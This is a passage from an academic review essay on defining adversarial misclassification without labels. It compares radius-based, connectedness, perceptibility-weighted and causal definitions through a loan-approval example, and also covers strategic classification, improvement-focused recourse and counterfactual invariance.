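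Even this improvement depends on the records. If the nearest repaying applicant on file had an income of 4.6 and savings of 3.0, the distance would be 1.41 and the radius 0.71. B and C would again count as errors, although the model classifies both forms correctly. Keeping k at or below 1/2 prevents the records from implying different labels for the same form, but a ball can still cross the true boundary where records are sparse.

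Chowdhury and Urner also tried using the idea to train networks, by adding artificial records from inside each ball to the data. They compared this with adding records from balls of a fixed size. On five artificial problems with two features, the adaptive version had the lowest error rate or came within 0.1 percentage points of it. On one of these, the error rate was 21% with the original data, 4% with adaptive balls and 37% with the largest fixed ones. On six small real datasets, the adaptive version had the lowest error rate or tied for it. These results are encouraging, but the training used k = 2/3, which is above the limit, and the robustness test tried only ten random points in each ball, a less thorough search than an attacker would make.

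The bank can apply the definition only to applicants whose label it knows, since ρ is the distance to a *different* label, which rules out this morning's applicants. The definition also still uses the old scale for pets. The ball would include the extra pet only if the nearest repaying applicant were at least 2 away, and a ball that large would also contain a great many real improvements.

### A path back to the records

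In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) ask whether a model's answer at x' connects to an answer that it got right in training, without using a radius. They study counterfactual explanations, and worry that the search for the nearest input with a different prediction may end in a small region where the model had no training data and its answer is an accident. They suggest that an explanation of a diagnosis would be useless to a doctor, and could be dangerous, if it rested on no actual medical case.

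An input x' is *justified*, in their sense, by a training example a if the model classifies a correctly and there is a continuous path from x' to a along which the model's answer never changes. "Connected" would be a better word than "justified", because the condition doesn't require the model to classify x' correctly.

A computer can't check every point on a path, so Laugel and colleagues replace the path with an *ε-chain*, a finite sequence of inputs from x' to a. Each input is less than ε from the next, and the model assigns them all the same class. As ε shrinks, the chain comes closer to a continuous path. If ε is too large, the chain can jump across a thin strip where the model assigns a different class.

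To test for unconnected regions around an input x, they find the nearest training example, a₀, that the model correctly puts in another class. They draw many random points from the ball around x that reaches as far as a₀, run the model on them and keep the points that get the same prediction as a₀. A clustering program then groups the points that can be linked by chains, and everything in a₀'s group is connected. The other groups may still be connected to a more distant training example, or by a route that leaves the ball. They therefore add points from a surrounding shell that reaches to the next-nearest example, and keep adding shells until every group has either reached a training example or stopped growing. A group that stops growing before it reaches one counts as unconnected.

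Unconnected regions were common. With a random forest, in which many decision trees (here 200) vote on the answer, 37% of test inputs had an unconnected region nearby in an artificial dataset of two crescent shapes, 41% in a dataset of iris flowers, 63% in one of Boston house prices and 81% in one of criminal reoffending. In the reoffending data, an average of 27% of the sampled points with the opposite prediction were unconnected, though this varied greatly between inputs. In the Boston data, using a support vector classifier, which draws a smoother boundary, reduced the share of inputs with an unconnected region nearby from 63% to 29%.

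Laugel and colleagues then applied three published explanation methods to inputs where more than a quarter of the sampled points were unconnected. Only 63% to 70% of the explanations were connected on the iris data, compared with 84% to 100% on the housing and reoffending data. They conclude, fairly, that the methods are vulnerable. However, on real data the methods mostly avoided unconnected regions, although nothing in their design makes them do so.

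Being connected to a training example is different from being close to it. In Laugel, Lesot and colleagues' workshop paper *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019), an explanation for an iris flower lay about 13 times as far from the nearest training example of its class as that example lay from its own nearest neighbour. Conversely, an input can be close to a training example and have no path to it. When Laugel and colleagues chose the classifier's settings to produce isolated regions, 17.8% of explanations were unconnected.

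Checking connectedness doesn't require a label for x, so the bank could test this morning's applicants using only the old records. But the test doesn't find the fault in the lending model. Change A gives the form (3.6, 2.0, 1), and the applicant who repaid has the form (3.8, 2.3, 0), which the model correctly approves. On the straight line between them, the score gains 0.5 from income and savings and loses 0.5 from the pet, so it stays at 6.1 throughout. The path never meets the boundary at 6, so A is connected. Changes B and C are also connected.

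The line passes through forms with half a pet, but the result doesn't depend on that, because A also has a path to any approved applicant with one pet who repaid. It doesn't depend on the numbers either. A linear model approves everything on one side of a flat boundary, and a straight line between two points on the same side can't cross it. If the model has correctly approved at least one applicant, every form it approves is therefore connected to that applicant. Laugel and colleagues note that logistic regression, which is linear, never produces unconnected regions, so their test can't detect a problem with a linear model even if its weights are absurd.

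A lack of connection doesn't prove an error either, because connectedness concerns only where a prediction comes from. A model may well be right about a kind of patient that was missing from its training data, and Laugel and colleagues grant that such extrapolation does no harm when the aim is prediction. They also mention that adversarial examples seemed to be connected to the training data in experiments still under way. If this holds generally, the test can detect isolated accidents but can't distinguish an adversarial example from a correct change of prediction.

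### Changes that an expert would overlook

A loan officer would give €10,000 of income more weight than one pet. A round ball counts the two changes as equal, and a path ignores the difference between them. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (Ballet, Renard and colleagues, 2019) bases its definition on what such an expert would check. Tabular data are data in rows and columns, like the bank's records. In the paper's example, an applicant knows that the model will reject her and decides to enter false information, but an expert may look over the form. The expert will check her income carefully and hardly glance at her pets, so the applicant does better to lie about the pets.

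Ballet and colleagues give each feature j a positive weight vⱼ that represents how likely the expert is to check it. If r is the list of changes to the features, the attacker's problem is to

minimise ‖v ⊙ r‖ subject to f(x + r) ≠ f(x) and x + r ∈ A

The operator ⊙ multiplies each feature's change by that feature's weight, so ‖v ⊙ r‖ is a weighted length, which they call the *perceptibility* of the change. A is the set of coherent records, and the condition x + r ∈ A excludes, for example, a negative age or a fraction in a yes-or-no field.

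Their algorithm, LowProFool (for "low profile"), looks for a solution by making small steps that reduce

L(x + r, t) + λ‖v ⊙ r‖

where t is the prediction the attacker wants, L measures how far the model is from giving it, and λ sets the price of being noticed. After each step the algorithm moves any feature that has left the range found in the data back to the edge of that range. At the end it returns the least perceptible version that changed the prediction.

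Ballet and colleagues tested LowProFool on neural networks trained on four credit datasets, using 250 test records from each. They compared it with DeepFool, which minimises the ordinary length of the change, and with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an image attack that moves every feature by the same amount in whichever direction increases the model's error.

| Dataset | Predictions changed (LowProFool / DeepFool / FGSM) | Average length (LowProFool / DeepFool) | Average weighted length (LowProFool / DeepFool) |
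|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 94% / 100% / 19% | 0.344 / 0.210 | 0.039 / 0.076 |
| Default Credit Card | 86% / 99.6% / 59% | 0.061 / 0.023 | 0.002 / 0.005 |
| Australian Credit | 97% / 100% / 0% | 0.710 / 0.500 | 0.210 / 0.263 |
| Lending Club Loan | 94% / 99.6% / 0% | 0.124 / 0.107 | 0.014 / 0.024 |

LowProFool makes longer changes than DeepFool but puts more of them into features with low weights. Its changes have a shorter weighted length, as expected, since DeepFool doesn't try to minimise it. The small drop in success rate is more informative. Ballet and colleagues also compare each change with the distance to the nearest other record in the data. For Default Credit Card, the weighted length was only about 6% of that distance. For Australian Credit it was nearly four times that distance, so by their own measure the altered record was less like the original than another customer's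 record was.

In the loan example, suppose the weights are 0.7 for income, 0.7 for savings and 0.1 for pets. The weighted length is then 0.10 for the extra pet (A), 0.23 for the real rise in income (B) and 0.28 for the exaggerated income (C). The pet is the change an expert would be least likely to notice. The shortest improvement in income and savings that ought to reverse the decision has a weighted length of 0.20. If a bank treated a changed prediction as an error whenever the weighted length was below, say, 0.15, it would therefore detect the error caused by the pet without counting any correct reversal for this applicant as an error. The weights have the same effect on this measure as rescaling the pets had on the round ball.

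### Overlooked changes and irrelevant ones

Ballet and colleagues claim to have generated adversarial examples, but they counted an attack as successful whenever f(x') ≠ f(x). This prediction-change comparison shows an error at x' only if the model was right about x and the correct answer stayed the same. They didn't restrict the test to records the model had classified correctly, so their success rate includes attacks on records it had misclassified. With two classes, a successful attack on such a record makes the model's prediction correct if the correct answer hasn't changed.

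It is harder to tell whether the correct answer stays the same. People classify photographs by looking at them, so a change they can't notice doesn't alter the label they give. A loan officer can't see from a form whether the applicant will repay, so if she overlooks a change to the form, we learn very little about whether the correct answer has changed.

Whether a change would be noticed does not determine whether it alters the correct decision. An applicant who adds €4,000 to her income, as in change C, might easily escape notice, yet the repayment rule gives a different answer for the new form. Claiming fifty pets would surely attract attention but leave the correct decision the same. The weighted length of that change is 5, far more than that of any change that matters in the loan example.

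*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 papers, distinguishes plausibility from semantic preservation. *Plausibility* means that the altered record looks realistic to an expert, and *semantic preservation* means that it still has the same meaning. In the paper's example, somebody changes a single entry on a loan application from "employed" to "unemployed". This is the smallest possible change by number of features, but the model would probably be right to reject the applicant, and an evaluator would be wrong to count that rejection as a successful attack.

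### Later tests of imperceptibility

Later work has mostly tried to make the altered records more realistic. Ballet and colleagues had treated whole-number features as continuous and dropped categorical features without a natural order, such as the purpose of a loan. In *Adversarial attacks for tabular data* (2021), Cartella and colleagues adapted three attacks to fraud detection, none of which needs access to the model's internals. According to *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), the method of Cartella and colleagues handles categories and whole numbers but not relations between features. It would therefore allow a form on which the total debt differs from the sum of the individual debts.

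Simonetto and colleagues did enforce such relations, and LowProFool then had almost no effect. They attacked five kinds of neural network on a credit-scoring dataset and counted every record that broke a rule as a failed attack. LowProFool reduced the accuracy of one network from 69.5% to 69.2% and left the other four unchanged. The networks were still vulnerable, since an attack that Simonetto and colleagues designed with the rules in mind reduced the same five accuracies to between 0.2% and 55.5%. LowProFool's high success rates in 2019 therefore seem to depend a good deal on records that no real applicant could have submitted.

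He, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, split imperceptibility into seven properties. Four of them are numbers:

- how far the record moves
- how many features change
- how far the record departs from the pattern of the data
- how much the attack disturbs features that normally vary little

The other three require knowledge of the subject: whether the attack avoids changing fixed features such as race, whether the values are possible, and whether related features still agree. He et al. tested five attacks on five datasets. LowProFool could run only on the two datasets without categorical features, where it was the most perceptible of the three attacks that look for a minimal change.

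This ranking is a little unfair, since none of the four numbers uses Ballet's weights, but the individual cases are harder to excuse. In two records from a diabetes dataset, LowProFool raised the patient's glucose from below 90 to 199, and in one of them it also raised the body-mass index from around 30 to 67.1. The method is supposed to spare important features, yet these two counted most in the model's prediction. According to He and colleagues, a glucose level of 200 indicates diabetes. A patient at 199 may well be diabetic, so a model that changes its prediction to "diabetic" has not obviously made an error.

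DeepFool produced an even stranger case in data on reoffending. It changed the record of an 80-year-old man with no previous offences, making him 18 with 38 previous offences and changing his race, but left his age group as "greater than 45". The model raised his risk from "medium-low" to "high". This counted as a successful attack, although it would be more worrying if the model hadn't raised the risk after such a change.

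One way to avoid unrealistic records is to require the altered record to resemble the data. In *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, He, Stevens and colleagues (2025) train a network to compress each record into a short list of numbers and rebuild the record from it. They alter this list slightly before rebuilding, which tends to preserve the usual relations between features. Their *in-distribution success rate* is the share of adversarial examples that a statistical test can't distinguish from the data. On six datasets, this method produced far fewer outliers than attacks that alter the features directly.

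A realistic record can still deserve a different label from the original. Change B is realistic, and the model is right to approve her. The record of the applicant who repaid is also realistic, because it comes from a real person. The attack must keep the altered record close to the original in compressed form, but this still means using a ball with a radius, now in the compressed space. Success is again defined as f(x') ≠ f(x), so the method makes the altered records more believable but doesn't make it more certain that the model misclassifies them.

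As far as the published descriptions show, no loan officer or doctor has judged the records in these experiments, so we don't know whether a loan officer would notice the extra pet. Simonetto and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no proposed measure of imperceptibility for tables had been compared with human assessments. He, Ouyang and colleagues inspected cases themselves, using common knowledge and medical reference values, and the 2025 method relies on a statistical test. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026), which tests four attacks on loan data, calls them "stylised approximations of manipulation in tabular data". It recommends that future attacks follow the ways applicants could plausibly manipulate a form.

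### Where the weights come from

Ballet and colleagues didn't ask an expert for the weights either. They used the correlation of each feature with the target, ignoring its sign, and scaled the results. They chose this method because it is simple and might imitate an expert's intuition, and they say other choices are possible. But it has a serious difficulty, which is that the weights standing in for the expert's judgment are computed from the same records the model learns from.

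In Freiesleben's version of the loan story, pets and repayment went together in the past records, so the weight for pets could be substantial. Suppose the weights are 0.65 for income, 0.65 for savings and 0.4 for pets. The extra pet now has a weighted length of 0.40, against 0.22 for the real rise in income and 0.26 for the exaggerated one, which makes it the most noticeable change instead of the least. The measure fails exactly when the model has learned a misleading pattern from the data, because the weights reflect the same pattern.

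The measure can also fail in the opposite way, by giving too little weight to a feature that matters. Ballet and colleagues use Pearson's coefficient, which only detects relationships that roughly follow a straight line. If the youngest and the oldest applicants default most often and the middle-aged ones least, the correlation between age and default may be close to zero. Age would then get a very low weight, and an attacker could change it by decades while barely increasing the measured perceptibility, even though the correct answer might well change too.

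Ballet and colleagues attribute their adversarial examples to the difference between how important a feature is to the model and how important it is to an expert. This describes the problem with counting pets well, but it requires an expert who knows more than the correlations in the training data. Freiesleben also weights the features, but proposes to get the weights from a causal model.

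## Judging a change by causal structure

Weights based on correlation failed in the loan example because pets and repayment went together in the bank's records. Freiesleben mentions two possible reasons. Pets are expensive, so people who keep several tend to have more money, or else people with pets also tend to have children and are more reliable for that reason. Either way, a third factor causes both, and giving an applicant a goldfish would not help her repay. Unlike a correlation, a causal graph can represent this, because it can omit the arrow from pets to repayment however closely the two go together in the data.

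Freiesleben therefore suggests that a causal model could replace the missing labels. Given a true causal model, he writes, misclassification comes from altering a correctly classified input enough to change the prediction, "but in a way that violates the causal structure". Adversarials are then "small modifications in causally irrelevant features that unjustly influence the prediction". He offers this as a roadmap at the end of his paper and admits that he has not supplied the formal definition. The definition is still worth writing out, because a causal model might provide a reason why the correct label stays the same, which neither the ball nor the bank's records could provide.

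### Deriving an unchanged label from a graph

A *directed path* is a chain of arrows that all point the same way. In the loan graph, one such path runs from income through savings to repayment, and none starts at pets. Call a feature *causally irrelevant* to an outcome Y if no directed path leads from it to Y. Freiesleben's two sentences then amount to four conditions. An altered input x' is adversarial to x if

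- **closeness:** d(x, x') < ε
- **initial correctness:** f(x) = y, where y is the true outcome for the original
- **prediction change:** f(x') ≠ f(x)
- **irrelevance:** every feature on which x and x' differ is causally irrelevant to Y.

Irrelevance is the new condition, and it replaces a label for x'. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* separately requires that x and x' belong to the same true class, whereas here that follows from the causal graph.

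Suppose somebody intervenes on a set of features A, none of which has a directed path to Y. To work out Y for a particular individual, we start with the equation for Y, which needs the values of Y's direct causes. Their equations need the values of their own direct causes, and so on back, until only background terms are left. Every variable that comes up on the way has a directed path to Y, so no feature in A ever comes up. The intervention replaces only the equations for A and leaves the individual's background terms, u, as they were. The calculation therefore goes exactly as before, and

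Y(u, do(A = a')) = Y(u)

where the left side is the value Y would have had under the intervention. This is truth proximity, c(x') = c(x), with c standing for the individual's actual outcome. The argument uses neither the equations nor the value of u, and it doesn't require anyone to know what the outcome is. If the prediction nevertheless changes, the model is wrong about x or about x'.

When the applicant gets a pet (change A), only the equation for pets is removed. Repayment still depends on an income of 3.6 and savings of 2.0, so she would default as before, and the model's approval is an error. The real rise in income (B) and the higher income with unchanged savings (C) both alter a feature that affects repayment, so the derivation doesn't apply to them. The earlier definitions identified the error in A only with a well-chosen scale or weight for pets, or with a tester who declared pets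 irrelevant in advance. The causal definition relies on the same knowledge as the tester, but records it in a graph that other people can examine and dispute.

Freiesleben keeps the word "small", but the size of the change no longer matters to the argument. The definition based on the ball required a small ε to make truth proximity plausible, while here ε only reflects how inconspicuous the attacker wants to be.

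Requiring the model to be right initially still serves only to locate the error. Suppose another applicant has the same income and savings and really owns one pet. The model approves her with a score of 6.1, although she would default. When the pet dies, her score falls to 5.6 and the model correctly rejects her. An irrelevant change altered the prediction, but the original decision was the mistake, and nobody would call the new form an attack. With three or more classes, the prediction can also change from one wrong answer to another. Freiesleben's formal definition of an adversarial includes such cases because it doesn't require the model to be right about x, but his roadmap leaves them out.

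The roadmap also leaves out some errors that matter more. Suppose the bank replaces its model with one that ignores pets but approves anyone whose income and savings total at least 5.8. Raising the original applicant's income to 3.75 raises her savings to 2.075, so the new model approves her with a total of 5.825, but she would still default. A small change has turned a correct prediction into an incorrect one. Because income affects repayment, however, the irrelevance condition fails and the new application doesn't count as adversarial.

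Irrelevance is thus sufficient but not necessary for the outcome to stay the same. A bank that has the whole structural causal model could drop the irrelevance condition and require Y(u, do(A = a')) = Y(u) directly, which would cover the example of the badly placed threshold as well as the pets. If the bank has only the graph and not the equations, it can establish this equality only for irrelevant features.

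### What the derivation assumes

Judging a change this way requires a correct causal graph. Freiesleben's remark that pets are expensive suggests that the loan graph is missing an arrow from pets to savings. Suppose an applicant whose income and savings add up to 6.05 spends €1,000 on a pedigree dog. The total falls to 5.95, and she would now default. An evaluator using the old graph would conclude that the dog had changed nothing. The lending model is even further off, since it raises her score to 6.45.

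The change must also affect only the irrelevant features. Suppose, somewhat more realistically, that some applicants have partners who help with their repayments. If an applicant's new partner moves in and brings a dog, only the number of pets changes on her form. Pets are still causally irrelevant, but she is more likely to repay because her partner, who doesn't appear on the form, may now help. A false entry avoids this problem because writing "1" in the box for pets changes nothing except the form.

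Finally, Y has to be the outcome itself, not someone's verdict on it. A loan officer who reads an application form bases her verdict on what the form contains. If she favors dog owners, an arrow leads from pets to her verdict, and adding a dog may change the "correct" label. The derivation then fails even though dogs have no effect on repayment. This is awkward for Freiesleben, who says in his formal definitions that the true label often comes from expert human evaluation. His lending model has also learned from the bank's past admission policy. If it predicts whether the bank's staff would have approved an applicant, pets could well be among the causes of the label.

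### Irrelevant changes and inconsistent values

The phrase "violates the causal structure" could mean that somebody has changed a feature that doesn't affect the outcome, which is the irrelevance condition above. It could also mean that the altered features have values that the equations would not produce together.

Freiesleben's text supports both. His sentence about "causally irrelevant features" points to irrelevance. Elsewhere in the paper he describes inconsistency, explaining that badly chosen distances lead to misclassified images because tiny changes break real-world dependencies between variables. His example is a person who has about twenty pets on an income of €10,000 a year, which is unrealistic because so many pets would cost too much.

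The three changes in the loan example show how the two meanings differ. In the table, a change is inconsistent if its new values are not the ones the equations give after an intervention on a single feature.

| | Are all the changed features irrelevant to repayment? | Do the values fit the equations? | Would she repay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: she declares one pet | yes | yes | no |
| B: her income really rises, and her savings follow | no | yes | yes |
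| C: she enters a higher income, savings unchanged | no | no, savings should be 2.2 | depends on what happened |

Change A violates the structure only in the sense of irrelevance, C violates it only in the sense of inconsistency, and B does not violate it. *CAFÉ* (2025), a method for testing machine unlearning (the removal of something a trained model has learned), uses two standard terms that describe the difference between B and C. The *total effect* of a feature is its effect when the variables it influences are free to respond, as savings are in B. The *controlled direct effect* is the effect that remains when those intermediate variables are held fixed, as savings are in C.

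Whether C is an error depends on why the form changed. If the applicant still earns €36,000 but writes down €40,000, her finances are the same, so she would default and the model is wrong to approve her. If instead she really got a raise to €40,000, her savings would have grown to €22,000, but she spent €2,000 on repairing the roof. Her income and savings then add up to 6.0, so she would repay and the model is right to approve her.

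In both stories, the original form reads (3.6, 2.0, 0) and the new one reads (4.0, 2.0, 0). Any test that uses only the two forms and the model's answers must therefore classify the lie and the roof the same way, and it will be wrong about one of them. This problem is more serious than a poorly chosen radius because no change to the distance measure could fix it.

A more detailed graph can distinguish a lie about income from a real rise in income. It has separate variables for the applicant's income and the number in the income box. Income affects the number, and the number affects the model's decision, but no arrow leads from the number to repayment. The lie is an intervention on the number alone, which is causally irrelevant to repayment, so the derivation shows that she would still default. The rise is an intervention on income itself, so the irrelevance condition doesn't apply. Both interventions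 produce the same form, so someone still has to find out which one took place, perhaps by asking for a payslip.

Inconsistency is a poor substitute for this information and at best a reason to look more closely. A careful liar could enter the numbers from change B, an income of 3.9 and savings of 2.15, without having either. Her numbers would fit the equations and she would default, while the honest applicant with the mended roof has numbers that don't fit. What should count as a fit is also unclear, because an intervention on income and savings together, do(I = 4.0, S = 2.0), produces C exactly. A definition based on inconsistency would have to say which features people can change at the same time, and real life has no such limits.

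### Gaming a model and improving the outcome

The neighbouring field of *strategic classification*, which studies people who know how a model will judge them and adapt accordingly, had already worked out much of this for a different purpose. *Strategic Classification* (2015) describes gaming as behaviour that involves no lying and breaks no rule, but gains somebody an advantage that the rules were not meant to give. By that description, buying a dog to get a loan is gaming and inventing one is something worse. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) instead defines a response to the model as *gaming* if it changes the prediction but not the true outcome, and as *improvement* if it also changes the outcome for the better. This definition doesn't depend on honesty, so buying a dog and inventing one are both gaming.

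Their example is a software company that counts an applicant's contributions to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better programmers, the causal arrow runs from contributions to skill, and applicants who contribute more to get the job will improve. If skilled programmers merely tend to contribute more, the arrow runs the other way and the extra work is gaming. The company's records might look the same in both cases.

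To make this exact, Miller and colleagues put the features, the true outcome Y and the prediction into one causal model, and treat a person's response as an intervention on the features she changes. The improvement that a classifier f brings about in people with features x is

I(f; x) = E[Y after their response to f, given that X was x] − E[Y, given X = x]

where E stands for the expected value. If we score repayment as 1 and default as 0, then I is 0 for the applicant who responds by acquiring a pet and 1 for the applicant who responds by earning more, as in change B. Averaging over the population gives I(f). A classifier incentivises improvement if I(f) is positive and gaming otherwise.

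This average is useful for designing a classifier, but it is too coarse for judging a single prediction. It can be positive even when many people game. If nobody responds to a classifier, I(f) = 0, so the classifier technically incentivises gaming under this definition. Here we instead apply the informal definition to one person, and count as gaming any unjustified change they make on purpose in a favourable direction.

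The definition applies to a person's response, not to the features the classifier uses. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) mentions a student who studies to raise a test score and learns something by doing so. The score doesn't cause knowledge, but studying may be the easiest way to raise the score. Miller and colleagues prove that this can happen, using a model in which a feature X affects the outcome Y, Y affects a feature Z, and the classifier uses only Z. When changing X and Z together takes less effort than changing Z alone, people change both, and Y improves.

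Their main theorem concerns how much we must know to encourage improvement. It shows that a procedure that always finds a classifier that incentivises improvement, or reports that none exists, could also recover the direction of every arrow in a causal graph whose arrowheads have been erased. We would run the procedure once for each line in the graph, treating the variable at one end as the outcome and letting people freely change only the variable at the other end. If the arrow runs from the changeable variable to the outcome, the procedure will find a suitable classifier, assuming that people can always set a cause so as to raise its effect on average. If the arrow runs the other way, the changeable variable can't affect the outcome, because a directed path between them would create a cycle, which the graph can't contain. The procedure must then report that no suitable classifier exists.

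Observational data generally don't reveal the directions of the causal arrows, so the procedure needs causal knowledge from another source. The same is true of every definition of adversarial misclassification that does without labels, because knowing whether changing each feature would change the outcome means knowing which features affect it. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) likewise says that handling causality requires assumptions about the causal structure. *Gaming Helps!* suggests gaining such knowledge by watching how people respond to the model and what happens to them afterwards. For example, if applicants respond to a bank's model by buying dogs but default as often as before, the bank has evidence that owning a dog doesn't reduce defaults.

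### Advice that fools the model

*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) applies the same distinction to *recourse*, meaning advice to a rejected person on how to get a different decision. The paper calls a change to a favourable prediction *acceptance* and a change to a favourable real outcome *improvement*. Counterfactual explanations and an earlier method called causal recourse aim only at acceptance. Causal recourse uses a causal model to predict how changing one feature will affect the others, which keeps the new values consistent, but it ignores whether the person's action affects the real outcome.

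In a toy example of what can go wrong, a hospital wants to admit only visitors who are free of Covid, and a model predicts this from vaccination status and symptoms. Half the visitors are vaccinated. Vaccinated visitors are free of Covid and unvaccinated visitors are infected, with 9% exceptions in each group. Infected visitors have symptoms and the others don't, with 5% exceptions. The trained model admits all visitors without symptoms and no others. Getting vaccinated has a cost of 0.5 and suppressing symptoms has a cost of 0.1, so causal recourse recommends that everyone the model rejects suppress their symptoms, for instance with cough drops.

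All of them then get in, though none of them is any less infected. The model was right about roughly 95% of these people before they followed the advice and about 5% afterwards, because the cough drops reverse every prediction without changing who is infected. The 5% are visitors whom the model had wrongly turned away, so for them the cough drops correct a mistake. The same irrelevant change therefore produces an adversarial input in about 95% of cases and a correct admission in the rest, depending only on whether the model's original prediction was correct.

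König and colleagues replace the aim of acceptance with a measure of improvement. For a person with features x_pre who takes action a, it is

γ(a) = P(Y_post = 1 | do(a), x_pre)

which is the probability of a favourable outcome after the action, given what was known about the person before it. Consider an unvaccinated visitor with symptoms. She could be infected, with the usual symptoms (0.91 × 0.95 = 0.8645), or she could be one of the exceptions who is healthy but has symptoms anyway (0.09 × 0.05 = 0.0045). Her chance of being healthy is therefore 0.0045 / 0.869, or about 0.5%. Cough drops leave it there. Had she got vaccinated, the same background terms would have made her healthy in every case where she is now infected, so γ is about 99.5% for vaccination. The method recommends the cheapest action for which γ reaches a chosen target.

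König and colleagues tested this on simulated data, where they knew the true causal model and could compute each action's effect. In one dataset, programmers' experience and education affect their skill, which affects their recorded GitHub activity. The model predicts skill from experience, education and GitHub activity. The results below are averages over ten runs with 200 people each. Both causal methods use the individual's own background terms and a target of 95%.

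| Method | Accepted | Improved | Accepted by a retrained model | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | 100% | 0% | 76% | 1.34 |
| Causal recourse | 100% | 0% | 66% | 0.11 |
| Improvement-focused recourse | 98% | 98% | 98% | 11.23 |

The two methods that aim at acceptance told people to polish their GitHub profiles, and everybody who followed the advice fooled the model. König and colleagues remark that an employer who promises to honour such advice makes a "binding commitment to misclassification". The promise may also be worth little to the applicant, because another model trained on the same data would often reject her. Improvement-focused recourse told people to get a degree or more experience, which takes much more effort.

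The contrast is so complete partly because König and colleagues chose how hard each feature was to change in their simulation, and they made GitHub activity very easy to change. Their method also used the correct causal model, which a real employer would not have. They acknowledge that such models are rarely available and that some targets, such as suitability for a job, are vague. Still, the experiment shows that even when a model is accurate on its original data, an easy change can alter its prediction for everyone it rejects without altering anyone's actual outcome.

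Another of their datasets confirms that irrelevant features are not the only problem. All three of its features affect the outcome, so no irrelevant change is possible. Causal recourse again got everybody accepted, but only 44% to 49% had a favourable outcome. The model accepted people once their estimated chance of a favourable outcome reached 50%, and the outcome was partly random. Slightly more than half of the acceptances were therefore wrong for the individual, though each looked reasonable on the model's estimate. The loan example avoids this difficulty because income and savings completely determine repayment, which Miller and colleagues describe as the strongest possible causal model.

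Freiesleben's word "unjustly" suggests that the person who makes an irrelevant change is at fault. König and colleagues, however, say that gaming need not be bad and may be justified if the model's behavior is morally questionable. They describe a visitor who is turned away from an event because the model associates her country of origin with Covid, although it has no effect on her risk. She should be told that a different country of origin would have lowered her predicted risk, since this gives her grounds to contest the decision. A cheat could use the same pair of inputs to fool the model, but for her they are evidence that she was treated wrongly.

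### Causes of the outcome and causes of the prediction

A search found no later work that cites Freiesleben and formalises misclassification causally. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) cites him but explicitly does not define adversarial examples by misclassification. It reuses counterfactuals as adversarial examples during training and stays close to the older idea of an imperceptible perturbation.

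Other recent papers use causal language for related problems, but they focus on what causes the *prediction*. *CausAdv* (2024) identifies which filters, or small pattern detectors, inside an image classifier count as causal for the predicted class. One of its tests flags an image as adversarial if it has very few or no causal filters. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) treats the classifier as the causal model and looks for images very similar to a given image that the classifier would classify differently.

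Causes of this kind are much easier to study, because anyone with access to the model can change its inputs and observe the effect. But they can't show whether a change of prediction is justified. In the lending model, each pet adds 0.5 to the score, so pets are a cause of the prediction. They are not a cause of repayment, however, and no experiment on the model alone could reveal that.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) comes closer to Freiesleben's idea. It shows two counterfactual explanations for a classifier that sorts faces into smiling and not smiling. In one, the mouth changes and the person smiles. In the other, the mouth stays the same and a watermark on the picture becomes more opaque. The paper calls the second a *false* counterfactual because the causal feature hasn't changed. Making that judgement requires knowledge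 from outside the model that watermarks have nothing to do with smiling.

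## Requiring invariance to a named attribute

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) has an analyst name one attribute, Z, that shouldn't affect the prediction, and requires the prediction to stay the same whatever value Z takes. The analyst doesn't have to draw the rest of the causal graph. For example, they can know that watermarks have nothing to do with smiling, which is much easier than knowing everything that makes a face count as smiling.

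Let X(z) be the input that would have occurred if Z had been z, with everything that doesn't depend on Z left as it was. A predictor f is *counterfactually invariant* to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) for all values z and z' of Z

apart from cases with probability zero. No label appears in this condition. CheckList's invariance tests, such as swapping the city in a tweet, compare particular pairs of this kind.

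In the loan example, let Z be the number of pets. Pets have no effect on income or savings, so changing Z changes only one box on the form. The model rejects the applicant with no pets and approves her with one, so change A violates invariance. The real rise in income (B) and the higher income with unchanged savings (C) leave the number of pets at zero. The definition doesn't compare those forms with the original, so it can't be used to decide whether they are adversarial. It also can't detect the error in a model that ignores pets but has too low a threshold, since that model is invariant.

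A violation proves an error only if three conditions hold. The analyst must name the attribute in advance, which here means already suspecting that the pets affect the output. Someone must be able to produce X(z'), or something close enough to it. And Z must be irrelevant to the correct answer, so that c(X(z)) = c(X(z')). This third condition is truth proximity restricted to changes in one attribute.

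### Dividing up the input

A loan form has a separate field for pets, but a text has no separate field for its sentiment. Veitch and colleagues therefore divide the input X by its causal relations with Z and the outcome Y, without having to specify which words belong to which part. The *unaffected part* of X is whatever Z does not influence. The rest consists of a part with a causal link to Y and a part with none. In the loan example, income and savings are the unaffected part, the pets field is the part with no causal link to repayment, and the third part is empty. A predictor is counterfactually invariant exactly when its output depends only on the unaffected part.

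The direction of the arrows between X and Y depends on the task. When a model reads a product review and predicts how many people will vote it helpful, the text causes the votes, so the prediction is in the causal direction. Here Z might be the review's sentiment, because changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" shouldn't make the review more or less helpful. When a model reads a film review and predicts the reviewer's star rating, the prediction is anticausal, because the reviewer writes the text to explain the rating and so Y causes X. Here Z might be the film's genre, because replacing Adam Sandler, a comedy actor, with Hugh Grant, an actor in romances, shouldn't change the predicted rating.

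In both cases, Z and Y can be correlated in the data although neither causes the other. One reason is *confounding*, where something else affects both. Book reviewers may be more cheerful than clothing reviewers, and book buyers may also mark more reviews as helpful. The other is *selection*, where Z and Y affect which cases enter the data. A dataset might include only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do, horror will be correlated with high ratings in the dataset. A model trained on such data learns to use any words that reveal Z to predict Y.

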